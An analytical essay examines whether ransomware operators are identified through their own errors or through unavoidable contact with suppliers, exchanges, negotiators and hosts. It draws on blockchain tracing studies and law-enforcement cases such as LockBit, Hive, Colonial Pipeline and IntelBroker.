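An exchange holds the keys to its customers' deposit addresses and may spend from many of them at once to save on fees. A program that applied the clustering rule blindly would treat all those customers as one person. Van Liebergen, Gomez and colleagues ran into this problem in *All your (data)base are belong to us* (2025), a study of attacks on databases. Of their 200 ransom-note addresses that had received money, three were deposit addresses inside exchanges. The researchers left those three out of the clustering to avoid blaming the exchanges' other customers. Some privacy tools cause the same confusion on purpose by having several strangers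 sign one joint transaction.

Clustering also misses many links between addresses. The 200 addresses fell into 178 clusters, and 128 of those contained just one address. Van Liebergen and colleagues think some attackers deliberately avoid spending from two addresses in the same transaction. Doing so hides the link between an operator's addresses, but not the payments themselves.

A payment from one address to another is much weaker evidence of common ownership than joint spending is. In April 2021, one address in the study received about 0.0049 bitcoin and, within hours, sent all of it to an address that the US Department of Defense attributes to North Korea. The attackers might be North Korean, they might have bought something from North Koreans, or the attribution might be wrong. The blockchain can't show which is true because it records the payment but not the reason for it.

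### Thirty-two groups and their bitcoin

The attacks in this study are simpler than most ransomware. The attacker scans the internet for database servers with a weak password or none, logs in, deletes the contents and leaves a note offering to return the data for bitcoin. The attacker needs no malware, and 94.4% of payments were $1,000 or less. Often the attacker could not return the data. When van Liebergen and colleagues set up fake databases as bait, attackers found them after 14 hours on average and copied either the first ten rows of each table or nothing at all.

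For their main study, van Liebergen and colleagues used records from LeakIX, a company that scans the internet for exposed servers. The records covered 60,427 compromised servers and 23,736 different ransom notes from May 2021 to April 2024. To find out how many attackers there were, the researchers first grouped notes with nearly identical wording, which gave 91 campaigns. Merging campaigns that shared a bitcoin address, an email address or a Tor site left 33 groups, and address clustering reduced these to 32.

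That last step joined only one pair, the two largest groups, which together account for 76% of the compromised servers and 90% of the $498,000 in ransoms that the researchers could find. Anyone relying on the notes alone would have missed that a single group dominated this kind of crime.

The researchers next asked whether the money led to anyone. Only 14 of the 32 groups had put a bitcoin address in their notes, by the study's table of groups, although its introduction gives the number as 15. Eleven of the 14 had received payments. The researchers followed the coins for three steps from the ransom addresses and compared what they found with a list of known services. For eight of the 11 groups they found no service. These are the other three:

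| Group | Servers | Known revenue | Services its bitcoin reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 45,778 | $449,922 | Seven exchanges and two payment services with identity checks, one exchange without them, one mixer |
| Second-highest earner | 1,506 | $28,365 | One exchange without identity checks |
| A very small group | 22 | $210 | One exchange with identity checks |

Only two of the 32 groups, then, had left a trail to a company that should know who its customers are.

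The largest group fits the contact explanation well. It had been collecting ransoms since at least April 2019, and over five years its money reached nine services that check identities, where police could ask for a name. The group was careful enough to use a new email address for each of its 123 infections of the bait databases, but it rotated only six bitcoin addresses among them. The group that earned only $210 also fits, because its money went to an exchange that checks identities.

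The second-highest earner is a problem for the contact explanation. Like everyone else, it had to convert its bitcoin into something else, but as far as the researchers could see, it did so only at TradeOgre, an exchange that didn't ask for identification. It differed from the largest group in its choice of exchange, which is the kind of choice the error explanation is about. Some attackers made much worse choices. The three deposit addresses inside exchanges, one of them at Coinbase, had appeared in ransom notes, so victims were paying directly into an exchange account, even though the attackers could have created private addresses for free.

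The figure of two groups probably underestimates what police could find, because three steps is a short trace and no list of services is complete. Most of the groups without a bitcoin address in their notes gave an email address or a Tor site where victims or investigators could ask for one. But van Liebergen and colleagues did not identify anybody. They had no power to demand customer records, and the largest group was still attacking servers in 2024. Police may never have looked closely at an operation that took less than half a million dollars in small amounts from victims all over the world.

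### Records on the victim's side

Operators can choose what to do with a ransom after it arrives, but they have little control over how the victim sends it. In *Showing the Receipts*, Cable, Gray and McCoy used this limitation to assemble the largest public dataset of ransom payments. Many victims hire negotiators, who often buy the bitcoin and send the payment too. Researchers had already noticed that a large share of the ransoms paid to the Conti group came from one cluster of addresses, which probably belonged to a negotiator or the trading desk he used. Cable and his co-authors found a second cluster closely connected to it. In a public collection of reported ransoms, 41% of the payments to groups that rent out ransomware had come from these two clusters.

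The negotiator apparently had no reason to hide where the money came from, so Cable, Gray and McCoy listed the addresses that the clusters had paid and looked for likely ransom addresses. They selected addresses that had received at least one bitcoin in no more than five payments and had sent the money either to a known ransomware address or to a destination that known ransomware addresses also used. In the second case, the recipient also had to have split the money the way groups and affiliates do. This search found 465 previously unpublished addresses, with $401 million in payments. A wider search based on similar patterns added 256 more. With the payments that victims and earlier researchers had reported, the dataset contains 1,013 addresses and $917 million, mostly from before 2023.

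To check the result, the three researchers used a second analysis firm's labels, which they had kept out of the search. According to those labels, 94% of the addresses had sent at least some money to high-risk destinations, such as ransomware groups or exchanges popular with criminals. Only eight addresses had sent most of their money to low-risk destinations.

This is good evidence for one part of the contact explanation. An operator might create a new address for every victim, make no mistakes, and still end up on the list because his victim's negotiator had paid other ransoms from the same place. He would have no way of knowing this and could prevent it only by refusing to deal with negotiators.

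However, the dataset links groups without identifying their members. Money from Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Karakurt, Royal and Akira went to many of the same destinations, which supports earlier reports that Conti's members carried on under other names. The overlap is partly a result of the method, since the researchers accepted new addresses only if they had a financial connection to known ransomware. Operators who kept their money completely separate would not be in the dataset. This source of data also ended during 2023, when both of the negotiator's clusters became inactive, perhaps because researchers had written about them or because the trading desk closed.

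### IntelBroker's $250 sale

In January 2023 a user called IntelBroker offered a key to a company's data on a crime forum for $250 in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. An undercover officer asked to pay in bitcoin instead, and IntelBroker gave him a bitcoin address. *United States of America v. Kai West*, the U.S. Department of Justice's criminal complaint of February 2025, includes an FBI agent's account of what followed.

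In its first transaction, on 12 October 2022, the bitcoin address received 0.00036551 bitcoin, then worth about $7, from another wallet. Somebody had opened an account at Ramp, a financial company, that same day and used it to create the wallet. The Ramp account was linked to a British provisional driving licence in the name of Kai Logan West. The same licence was linked to a Coinbase account from 2020, whose holder had registered as "Kyle Northern", but Coinbase's know-your-customer (KYC) data gave the name Kai West.

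Both accounts used one email address, so the FBI got a warrant for the mailbox. It contained a photograph of the licence, letters from a British university and a certificate for a course in cyber security. Microsoft's records showed that an account with this email address had used the same two internet addresses as an intruder who broke into one of IntelBroker's alleged victims. The owner of the mailbox had also watched several YouTube videos shortly before IntelBroker posted them on the forum, in one case about a minute before.

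The tracing also produced a false lead, so blockchain evidence alone would have left two suspects. On the day the $7 arrived, the whole amount moved from the wallet to an exchange account that seemed to belong to a person in another European country. The FBI investigated whether this person might be IntelBroker before concluding that West was.

IntelBroker's posts generally asked for Monero, one of them in capital letters. If the FBI is right about who he is, he made an exception for a $250 sale and gave the buyer a payment address that could be traced to his driving licence in two steps. The agent thought the wallet in between was an attempt to obscure the connection. If so, he knew the risk and accepted it, which makes the sale a violation in Reason's sense and therefore a slip. The contact was unavoidable, because nobody can sell data without receiving payment.

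In March 2023 an undercover officer bought stolen health insurance data from IntelBroker for about $1,000 in Monero, and the complaint contains no payment trail from that purchase. A complaint includes only enough evidence to justify an arrest, so the FBI may have learned more than it disclosed. Still, if West had refused bitcoin in January, the FBI probably would not have had this route to his name. It might have reached him later through the shared internet addresses, but in the complaint these appear as confirmation, after the payment had led to the mailbox.

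West was arrested in France in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *British Man Charged by US in ‘IntelBroker’ Corporate Hacks* (2025) reported that he was still in custody there when American prosecutors unsealed his indictment that June. The U.S. Department of Justice was seeking his extradition, and no court had convicted him. IntelBroker also differs from a typical ransomware operator because he mostly sold stolen data to strangers on a forum, where undercover officers could easily become customers.

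### E-Note's customer database

E-Note was a payment service and cryptocurrency exchange that prosecutors accuse of laundering money for criminals. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FBI Disrupts Virtual Money Laundering Service Used to Facilitate Criminal Activity*, American and foreign authorities seized its servers, websites and mobile apps in December 2025. The FBI had traced more than $70 million through E-Note and its network of money mules since 2017, all of it from ransomware and hacked accounts.

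American investigators had separately obtained earlier copies of the servers, which included customer databases and transaction records. Customers who found the website gone that December could not have known how old those copies were or who had already read them. As with First VPN, an operator who made no mistakes and used a new bitcoin address each time might still be in the database.

The database's contents are less clear. A laundering service has little reason to collect passports, but E-Note turned cryptocurrency into cash in various currencies and moved money across borders, and a customer who wants cash has to say where it should go. Bank details, the name of a mule or a delivery arrangement could each lead to someone, though not necessarily to the operator. The department named no customers when it announced the seizure. It charged the alleged owner, a Russian named Mykhalio Chudnovets,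 but AML Intelligence (2025) noted that the authorities had announced no arrests. The case therefore shows that careful customers were at risk, but not yet that any of them faced consequences. The seizure also came long after Chudnovets allegedly started laundering money for criminals in 2010.

### Colonial Pipeline's ransom

In May 2021 an affiliate of the DarkSide group attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel for the American east coast. The company shut down the pipeline for several days and paid 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. A month later the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 bitcoin. That was 85% of the bitcoin paid, which matches an affiliate's usual share. Because the price of bitcoin had fallen, the recovered amount was worth only about half of the ransom in dollars.

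The FBI traced the bitcoin through several transfers to an address that held most of it. Anyone with a list of the addresses could have done the same, but moving the bitcoin required the private key to that address. An FBI agent told the court that the bureau had the key, and the government did not explain how it got it.

We can't tell whether human error or unavoidable contact with the outside world explains this case without knowing how the FBI got the key. The affiliate may have left it on a rented server, which would be an avoidable error, but the FBI might also have got it from a partner, an informant or a service that held the coins for him. In the week after the attack, DarkSide said it had lost access to some of its servers, including the one for payments, which is consistent with several of these possibilities.

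The case shows that an operator can lose his money without being publicly identified. The department announced no arrest with the seizure. In January 2022, seven months after the FBI took the money, an American official said that one of the people Russia had just detained in raids on another group, REvil, was responsible for the Colonial attack. No public evidence connects that arrest with the tracing.

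### Mixers, Monero and exchanges without identity checks

The main objection to the contact explanation is that criminals already have ways to hide who receives a ransom. A mixer swaps an operator's coins for other people's. Monero conceals who paid whom. An exchange that doesn't ask for names has no customer identities to give police. If any one of these works reliably, police may have a record of a payment but no way to trace it to the operator.

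Only 42% of the ransom addresses in Cable, Gray and McCoy's dataset had sent money to a mixer. The true share may be higher, because the researchers searched for addresses with visible connections to other ransomware money, and mixing is meant to remove those connections. But many groups that earned hundreds of thousands of dollars at a time evidently didn't think mixing was worth the trouble, or trusted that nobody could reach them.

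Investigators seized money from Ianis Antropenko even though, according to prosecutors, he had used a mixer. They accuse him of attacking companies and individuals around the world with a ransomware strain called Zeppelin. *Justice Department Announces Seizure of Over $2.8 Million in Cryptocurrency, Cash*, an August 2025 statement from the U.S. Department of Justice, lists the seized assets as over $2.8 million in cryptocurrency from a wallet he controlled, $70,000 in cash and a luxury car. He had allegedly sent ransom money through ChipMixer, one of the largest mixers until an international police operation closed it in 2023. He had also allegedly exchanged cryptocurrency for cash and paid it into banks in structured deposits, which are kept small enough to avoid the reports that American banks must file on large cash deposits.

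The department did not say whether investigators traced Antropenko's coins through the mixer. Europol announced at the time of the ChipMixer operation that police had seized seven terabytes of data, some of which may have concerned him. Investigators could equally have found the wallet by searching a computer or by asking a bank about the deposits. Each of his precautions involved another company that might keep records. A mixer has to keep track, at least briefly, of which coins it owes to whom, and banks look for runs of deposits just under the reporting limit. When the department announced the seizure, Antropenko had been indicted but not convicted.

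Monero protects better against tracing, as IntelBroker's $1,000 sale suggests. Yet in the 23,736 ransom notes that van Liebergen and colleagues collected, they found 401 bitcoin addresses and only one Monero address, probably because victims have to be able to pay. A small business that has never owned cryptocurrency can buy bitcoin in an afternoon, but several large exchanges no longer sell Monero, including Binance, which dropped it in February 2024. An operator who insists on Monero therefore loses some payments. He can also take bitcoin and exchange it for Monero later. Investigators can then follow the ransom to the service he used for the exchange, but may lose it there. To get further, they would need that service's records or a mistake by the operator when he turns the Monero back into money.

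Police can close exchanges that don't check their customers' identities. In 2024 American and Dutch authorities shut down Cryptex, whose customers allegedly included ransomware operators, and the U.S. Department of Justice said the authorities had recovered millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Announcing charges in the case, the prosecutor Jessica Aber said that every step criminals take in pursuit of money "leaves another track". Authorities also shut down E-Note and TradeOgre in 2025. TradeOgre had seemed to protect the second-highest earner among the database attackers. Canadian police dismantled it that September, seized cryptocurrency worth 56 million Canadian dollars and said they would analyse its transaction data.

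An exchange of this kind may have no identity documents on file, but it still has records of which deposits paid for which withdrawals. Police who get those records can trace the money through the exchange to the next company that received it. An operator who used the exchange in 2021 can therefore lose its protection in 2025, because the blockchain still shows what he sent there. But police must find and seize the right exchange while someone still wants to pursue the case, and new exchanges open to replace the old ones.

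Some operators convert their bitcoin into stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to keep them worth one dollar each. This protects them from a price fall like the one that halved the value of Colonial's recovered ransom, but it gives the issuer power over their money. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can freeze the tokens at any address without the owner's key or name. In August 2025, a unit that Tether runs with the analysis firm TRM Labs and the blockchain Tron reported that it had frozen more than $250 million in the previous year. The companies' own figure covers every kind of crime, including frauds and thefts far larger than most ransoms, so it doesn't show how much of the money came from ransomware.

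Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way. Police have to get the key, as in the Colonial case, or seize the coins at an exchange before the owner withdraws them. They usually have little time. Of the 200 paid ransom addresses that van Liebergen and colleagues checked in April 2024, 195 were already empty.

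## What do servers and communication channels reveal?

The manufacturer that paid 6 bitcoin got the payment address from a chat page hosted on a server. The ransom note linked to that page, so the operator had to keep the page at the same address until the company had found the note, brought in a negotiator and decided whether to pay, which can take weeks. A leak site has to stay online even longer, because a threat to publish is more believable if people can see what the group published before. Affiliates need a control panel, a private website where they build copies of the ransomware, track victims and read the chats. The group also needs somewhere to store stolen files.

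Most ransomware operators rent their servers. The hosting firm has an account for each customer, a record of payments, and usually a log of the internet addresses from which the customer connected. It also has the server itself, so if police know which one they want and have the right legal order, the firm can copy the disk while the server keeps running, and the customer may never notice. The disk may contain logs, chats and the software behind the operators' control panel, which can have security flaws. Messages also leave records with the company that carries them and with whoever receives them.

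### Bulletproof hosts and their customers

Ordinary hosting firms generally obey court orders, which is why some operators prefer bulletproof ones. In July 2026, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment against two such firms from St. Petersburg, Media Land and ML.Cloud, and three Russians who allegedly ran them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, Media Land's owner advertised on criminal forums, and criminal groups used the two firms' services to attack 42 victims in 21 American states, causing more than $62 million in losses. Past customers include the ransomware groups LockBit and BlackBasta, according to the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*. The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting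 service* adds that one defendant, Kirill Zatolokin, was responsible for collecting payments.

The department announced no charges against customers and did not say whether investigators had Media Land's customer records. In March 2025, someone published a Media Land database with customers' purchases, account details and cryptocurrency addresses. Risky Bulletin's *Hackers leak data from major bulletproof hosting provider* says the files also showed what customers had hosted. A month earlier, an unknown person had leaked about 200,000 internal messages from BlackBasta. HEAL Security, a security news site, reports that these exposed several real identities, including Zatolokin's. The security firm Prodaft believes one attacker was behind both leaks. It was unclear whether the attacker had reached Media Land through BlackBasta's servers or BlackBasta through Media Land's.

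A grand jury had indicted Zatolokin in December 2024, before the leaks, so they did not lead American prosecutors to him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted* describes the charges as the result of a seven-year investigation. The leaks mattered more to Media Land's customers, because anyone could now compare their purchases with server addresses, chats and bitcoin payments from other sources. As with First VPN and E-Note, the database included even careful customers.

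In May 2026, an attack on the hosting firm 4VPS made public the internal data of a ransomware group that rented from it. webhosting.today's *A ransomware group's backend was leaked because their hosting provider got hacked* (2026) lists about 8,200 lines of internal chat, pictures of infected systems and bitcoin addresses among the contents. The same month, Dutch financial crime investigators arrested two men in a hosting case and seized more than 800 servers, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. That company told customers that their data was lost and unrecoverable, which was true for them, although the police had the servers.

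Unlike an operator's own error, a supplier's failure affects many customers at once. As an invented example, suppose an operator depends on five suppliers, and each has a 5% chance per year that police or hackers copy its records. The chance that at least one supplier fails is then about 23% in a year and 54% over three years. The operator's personal discipline doesn't lower that chance. He can choose better suppliers, but he can't inspect their security, and a firm that advertises to criminals also attracts police attention.

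The evidence from shared suppliers therefore strongly supports the contact explanation for why operators lose infrastructure. It gives weaker support for why operators are identified, because police had not identified most of First VPN's users even though, according to The Hacker News, the investigation had been running since December 2021.

### KillSec

KillSec was the group whose alleged main operator was 16 years old. Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation* says the group stole sensitive data and threatened to publish it. KillSec started in 2024, and police say that at least half of its roughly 1,000 attacks succeeded. Authorities took control of five central servers, several domains, the leak site and at least 110 terabytes of data. Kapko (2026), in *Authorities seize KillSec extortion group infrastructure, arrest 3 alleged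 members*, reports that the data included information on the group's proceeds.

Police also searched eight homes in four countries and made three arrests. Spanish police arrested the 16-year-old in Alicante, and British police arrested Fouad Eltibrizi, a Dutchman accused of negotiating for the group. According to Muncaster (2026), in *Police Target KillSec Ransomware Group with Arrests and Seizures*, the suspects also include an affiliate and a developer who had turned 18 in August.

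The authorities have not said publicly how they identified any of the suspects. In *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader* (Reddick, 2026), the Hamburg police say only that the investigation began in early 2025, after attacks in several countries, and that they identified at least four suspected members. Eltibrizi was indicted in September, and police must have known which homes to search before they announced the seizure. If the servers led to the suspects, investigators must therefore have had access to the servers before seizing them, as the FBI did with DanaBot's.

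Investigators may have identified the KillSec suspects in several other ways. KillSec's control panel was on Tor, but the group also used at least three Telegram channels, according to StealthMole's *Inside KillSec* (2025). Prosecutors accuse Eltibrizi of telephoning at least one victim as a KillSec representative. Phone companies keep records of calls, and victims sometimes record them. One of the teenagers may also have told a friend. Without knowing how the suspects were identified, we can't count the identifications as evidence for either human error or unavoidable contact with the outside world.

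Dmitry Volkov heads Group-IB, a security firm that took part in the operation. He said a group can replace its servers in weeks but not the people who build the platform and approve each attack. His firm has an interest in presenting the arrests as decisive, but by its account KillSec did depend on a small core team. The contact explanation best accounts for the loss of infrastructure, which, if Volkov is right, is the outcome that hurts a group least.

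### Break-ins at Hive and LockBit

Police can also break into a group's systems and watch. The FBI did this to Hive, which had collected more than $100 million in ransoms since June 2021. Agents got into its network in late July 2022 and stayed for about six months, apparently unnoticed. They copied decryption keys and gave them to more than 300 victims then under attack and over 1,000 earlier ones. The Justice Department estimated that this saved victims $130 million. In January 2023 the FBI searched servers that Hive had rented from a California hosting firm and found information on about 250 affiliates. American, German and Dutch authorities then shut the operation down but announced no arrests that day.

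LockBit was larger, and its business model put its affiliates' records in one place. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2024), the group supplied its affiliates' hosting and domains as well as the malware, and let them keep 60 to 80% of each ransom. In February 2024, after months inside its systems, police from ten countries took over its main platform. Eurojust (2024) reported 34 servers taken down in eight countries and two arrests, in Poland and Ukraine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and U.K. Disrupt LockBit Ransomware Variant*, authorities obtained decryption keys from the group's servers. Judges had also issued warrants that let the FBI disrupt U.S. servers that LockBit used to handle stolen data. When affiliates tried to log in, police told them in an on-screen message that investigators had their chats and their victims' details.

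The police did not explain how they had got in, but LockBit's administrator wrote a few days later that they had probably used a known flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. PHP's developers had fixed the flaw in August 2023. He said he had not installed the update because five years of "swimming in money" had made him lazy, and that backup servers without PHP were unaffected. If this is true, it was a slip caused by fatigue or complacency. But he also said the police might have used a previously unknown flaw. He had a reason to blame his own laziness, because affiliates would find a missed update less worrying than an informant or a weakness he couldn't fix.

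The revived group was breached again in early May 2025, when someone who claimed to be from Prague broke into its panel and published the database, covering December 2024 to April 2025. Castaño and colleagues found 75 user accounts in it, with passwords stored as readable text. Some were easy to guess, such as "Lockbit123". The database also contained the affiliates' contact IDs for an encrypted chat program, their login times, 208 negotiation chats and nearly 60,000 bitcoin addresses, of which only 19 had received money.

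The researchers speak of grave security mistakes, and storing readable passwords was certainly one. Because it was a decision about how to build the panel, it fits Reason's category of mistakes better than that of slips. Some affiliates also made errors. At least seven usernames resembled those of affiliates from before the 2024 police action, so these people had apparently returned under nearly the same names to a platform that police had already copied once. An affiliate with a new name and a strong password was still in the leak, because he had no control over how LockBit stored its data.

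It is harder to say whether a vulnerable server is a slip. Developers keep finding flaws in all widely used software, and users can't fix a flaw before someone finds it, so an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw hasn't benefited from anyone's carelessness. A missed update is different because the operator could have installed it. But ransomware groups earn much of their income from companies that missed an update, including companies with paid security staff. If so many professionals can't keep every server up to date, anyone who runs servers for years will probably miss an update occasionally, even though each miss is avoidable. The FBI has never publicly explained how it first got into Hive's network, so that case can't settle the question.

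If LockBit's administrator had installed the update, the police might not have got the keys or the affiliates' records at that time, but they could still have seized servers once they located them. The rented servers were in countries whose police were cooperating. In October 2024 Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues* reported that Spanish police had arrested the owner of a bulletproof hosting service and seized nine more servers with LockBit infrastructure, which no update to LockBit's software would have prevented.

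### Talking to strangers

An extortionist can't check who he is talking to, because a negotiation chat must be open to whoever found the ransom note, including people who don't intend to pay. In the leaked LockBit database, Castaño and colleagues saw that somebody had kept opening many of the chats over long periods. They suspect security researchers were checking for new messages. In one chat, an affiliate kept arguing with a victim's negotiator and eventually revealed the ID he had used on a hacker forum. He had to negotiate to extort the victim, but revealing the ID was a mistake.

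Recruiting affiliates creates the same problem. LockBit let newcomers join for $777, and 62 of the 75 accounts had the tag "newbie". Group-IB reports that security firms gained access to the affiliate panel of another group, RansomHub, but doesn't say whether they did so by applying as affiliates.

In a ransomware case that became public in November 2026, the FBI posed as both the victim and the attacker. *To Catch a Ransomware Scammer, FBI Posed as Both Victim and Attacker* (Thalen, 2026) describes an indictment against Juan Ricardo Palacio Escobar, who ran a data recovery company in Florida. The company told ransomware victims it could restore their files without paying a ransom. Prosecutors allege that he secretly bought the decryption keys from the attackers and charged his clients more than he had paid.

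In June an undercover agent asked the company for help on behalf of an invented business in Rhode Island. Another FBI employee, posing as a gang member, had encrypted files on the business's computer and left a note. Palacio emailed the supposed gang, asked for its lowest price and accepted 0.2 bitcoin, then worth about $13,000. His associate offered to decrypt the files for $13,260, on top of the $2,750 the company had charged for an assessment, and the FBI paid. Palacio then bargained the supposed gang down to about $6,000. According to the indictment, the company made $10,010 from the FBI.

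Palacio is accused of fraud, not extortion, so the case is only indirect evidence about ransomware operators. Still, he exchanged messages and money with people posing as the victim and the attackers for nearly two weeks, and apparently suspected neither. This wasn't a security error, because his alleged scheme required asking attackers for a price. A ransomware operator chooses whom to attack, so it is harder to lure him with an invented company. But the operator can't tell whether the person writing for a real victim is an employee, a hired negotiator or a police officer.

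Investigators can also identify a person through the companies and individuals that carry the messages. XSS was a Russian-language crime forum where First VPN advertised. Many of its users chatted through thesecure.biz, a private server for the messaging system Jabber. French investigators got court permission to intercept the server's traffic. In July 2025 the Paris prosecutor's office said the messages had revealed ransomware attacks and other crimes with at least $7 million in profits. Investigators identified the forum's suspected administrator through a second interception, and police arrested him in Kyiv.

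The users of thesecure.biz avoided ordinary messaging companies, which was considered good practice. But using a specialist service put many criminals' conversations in one place, where a single court order could cover them. The prosecutor did not say what in the messages identified the administrator, so the administrator may have made a mistake. He was also a middleman rather than an extortionist, and the prosecutor did not name any ransomware operators identified through the interception.

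Partners are contacts too, and any of them can betray an operator. This may partly explain the growing paranoia that Recorded Future (2025) found among Russian-speaking ransomware operators.

### Tor and hacked servers

A hidden site on Tor still runs on a physical machine rented from a host, who may be able to identify the customer. Tor hides which machine it is, so investigators need another way to find it.

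Police have often found the servers of ransomware groups that use Tor. LockBit, Hive and KillSec all used it, and police seized servers from all three. Ragnar Locker, a group suspected of attacking 168 companies, also used Tor. In October 2023 police took down five of its servers in the Netherlands, two in Germany and two in Sweden, according to Eurojust (2023). Industrial Cyber's *Europol reveals Ragnar Locker ransomware gang dismantled following multinational law enforcement operation* reported that police also closed the group's leak site on Tor and arrested its main developer in Paris.

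These cases show that servers using Tor can be found, but they don't show that police can defeat Tor itself. The misconfigured servers in Tippe and Tippe's count suggest that investigators often get around Tor through errors in how people set up their sites. There is also some evidence that police have traced a user through Tor directly. In 2024 the German broadcaster NDR reported that police had identified an administrator of a child abuse site by watching Tor relays for long periods and matching the timing of traffic. The Tor Project, which develops the software, replied that he had probably used an outdated chat program without a newer protection against such attacks. If so, the tracing worked partly because he hadn't updated the program.

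An attacker who hacks a server instead of renting one has no customer account to seize. But the server's owner may discover the intrusion and remove it at any time, which is a serious problem for a group storing 110 terabytes of stolen files, though it matters little to an attacker who needs a relay for an afternoon. The owner and the hosting firm may also have logs, and as victims they have good reason to help the police. Many criminals rent access to machines that others have hacked, so they still depend on a supplier. American authorities dismantled one such supplier, 911 S5, in May 2024. It had sold connections through millions of infected home computers.

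No one seems to have published figures on how many ransomware groups operate entirely on hacked machines, or how long those groups last. Police also don't announce the hidden sites they have failed to locate, so a list of successful seizures can't show how often Tor protects its users.

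## If contact cannot be avoided, why do so many operators stay free?

Most ransomware groups have never faced a publicly known arrest, seizure or takedown. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?* (2024), Tom Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues examined 134 groups that had named 12,250 victims on leak sites between December 2019 and March 2024. They searched for news of arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, leak-site takedowns and free tools for decrypting victims' files. They found 29 actions against 25 groups and none against the other 109, or 81%.

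Neither explanation easily accounts for this. All 109 groups had to reach victims and collect money, and it is hard to believe that none made careless errors.

The true number of actions is probably higher. The researchers read only the first three pages of Google results for each search, may have missed news in languages they don't speak, and left out takedowns of servers other than leak sites. Police also keep some actions secret. But the count includes work by people other than police, such as security companies that released decryptors and Ukrainian activists who took down the Trigona group's leak site.

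Many of the actions also came late. On average, arrests came 399 days after a group had named its first victim, and sanctions came after 727 days. In 12 of the 29 cases the group had already stopped naming victims or had changed its name:

| Action | Group had already stopped or rebranded | Group continued | Group stopped | Group rebranded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sanctions | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
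| Frozen cryptocurrency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Decryptor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leak-site takedown | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Takedown with arrest, decryptor or both | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Meurs and his co-authors describe the 17 cases in the last three columns as 17 groups, but they are 17 actions. LockBit and another group, Cl0p, each appear twice among the eight cases where the group continued, so only six groups carried on.

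Five of the seven groups that stopped did so after losing their leak sites, although nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the researchers interviewed thought takedowns were only symbolic. But ransomware brands tend to be short-lived anyway. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average strain in 2022 lasted 70 days. They tested whether the share of groups that stopped was greater than zero, which is a weak test because some would have stopped without police action. Comparing the groups with similar ones that police had left alone would have been more informative.

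The count ends in March 2024, and many new groups have appeared since. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a study of Russian cybercrime by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, counted 34 new extortion sites in the last eight months of 2024 and 60 in the first nine months of 2025. Police could be acting more often than before while reaching a smaller share of groups.

### Which groups police go after

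Police can't pursue every group, so they choose which ones to target. One Dutch officer advised the researchers to leave out groups with fewer than about 20 victims because they were "not that interesting". In line with this, groups with more victims were more likely to face an action, as were groups that had attacked more large companies. The number of victims in critical sectors such as energy and health made no clear difference. Neither did the number of American victims, even though the United States took part in 20 of the 29 actions.

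The finding about victim numbers fits the contact explanation as well as it fits the idea that police priorities decide who gets caught. A group with 500 victims has held far more negotiations and received far more payments than a group with five, so it would be exposed more often even if police picked their targets at random.

The finding about large companies is better evidence that priorities matter, because it holds after allowing for the total number of victims. But large companies can also afford forensic investigators and professional negotiators, who collect more evidence than a small firm would.

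The study's introduction lists a long-running leak site among the factors that make an action more likely, but its statistical results show the opposite. If those results are right, they seem to contradict the contact explanation, since a longer career should mean more contacts and more risk. A simpler reading is that some leak sites were short-lived because police shut them down.

### Named but free

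Some operators were arrested only years after they were identified, and others have still not been arrested. Three of them show how weakly identification and arrest are linked.

Mikhail Matveev, a Russian who called himself Wazawaka, was unusually indiscreet for a ransomware operator. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) describes him as remarkably talkative on crime forums. After the site published his name in January 2022, he confirmed it in selfie videos. In May 2023 American prosecutors unsealed two indictments accusing him of attacks with LockBit, Babuk and Hive ransomware, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information. He later posted a picture of a T-shirt with his wanted poster on it.

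Human error is a good explanation for how Matveev lost his anonymity, but he then lived openly in Russia for almost three years. An FBI official quoted in the IRS's *Russian national charged with ransomware attacks against critical infrastructure* (2023) complained that such people "sit in a country where they feel safe and protected". Matveev had said much the same on a forum in 2021: "Love your country, and you will always get away with everything." InCyber's *Does the indictment of "Wazawaka" signal a shift in the Kremlin's stance* quotes him as saying that American sanctions meant Russia wouldn't extradite him.

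In November 2024 Russia charged him anyway. According to The Record's *Ransomware suspect Wazawaka reportedly arrested by Russia*, prosecutors said he had written malware that January to extort businesses, which carries up to four years in prison or a fine. A researcher who contacted him reported that he had paid two fines, lost a substantial amount of cryptocurrency and was out on bail. The Record could not confirm this, and no verdict seems to have become public since. The intelligence firm Intel 471 thought local officials might simply have been trying to extort money from a rich man. His name had been public since early 2022, and nothing suggests that a new mistake led to the charge.

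The second case is the operator known as UNKN, or UNKNOWN, who spoke for REvil on Russian crime forums. REvil appeared in 2019, just as an earlier group, GandCrab, was closing down and boasting in its farewell message that "you can do evil and get off scot-free". Many experts believed the same people were behind both groups. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in April that Germany's federal police had named a 31-year-old Russian, Daniil Shchukin, as UNKN and as the head of both groups. SecurityWeek's *German Police Unmask REvil Ransomware Leader* reports that the police counted 130 extortion attempts, 25 of which brought in more than $2 million in total. The police presumed he was in Russia and thought he lived in Krasnodar, but did not rule out travel.

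No slip is visible in this case. KrebsOnSecurity found little to connect Shchukin with UNKN's forum accounts. But his name had appeared in a February 2023 court filing in which the US Justice Department sought to seize cryptocurrency from REvil's attacks. The filing tied him to a wallet containing more than $317,000. The first public trace of him therefore concerned money, which fits the contact explanation, but investigators have not explained how they connected the wallet to him. He may have made a mistake that they chose not to describe. The identification is also an accusation that no court has tested.

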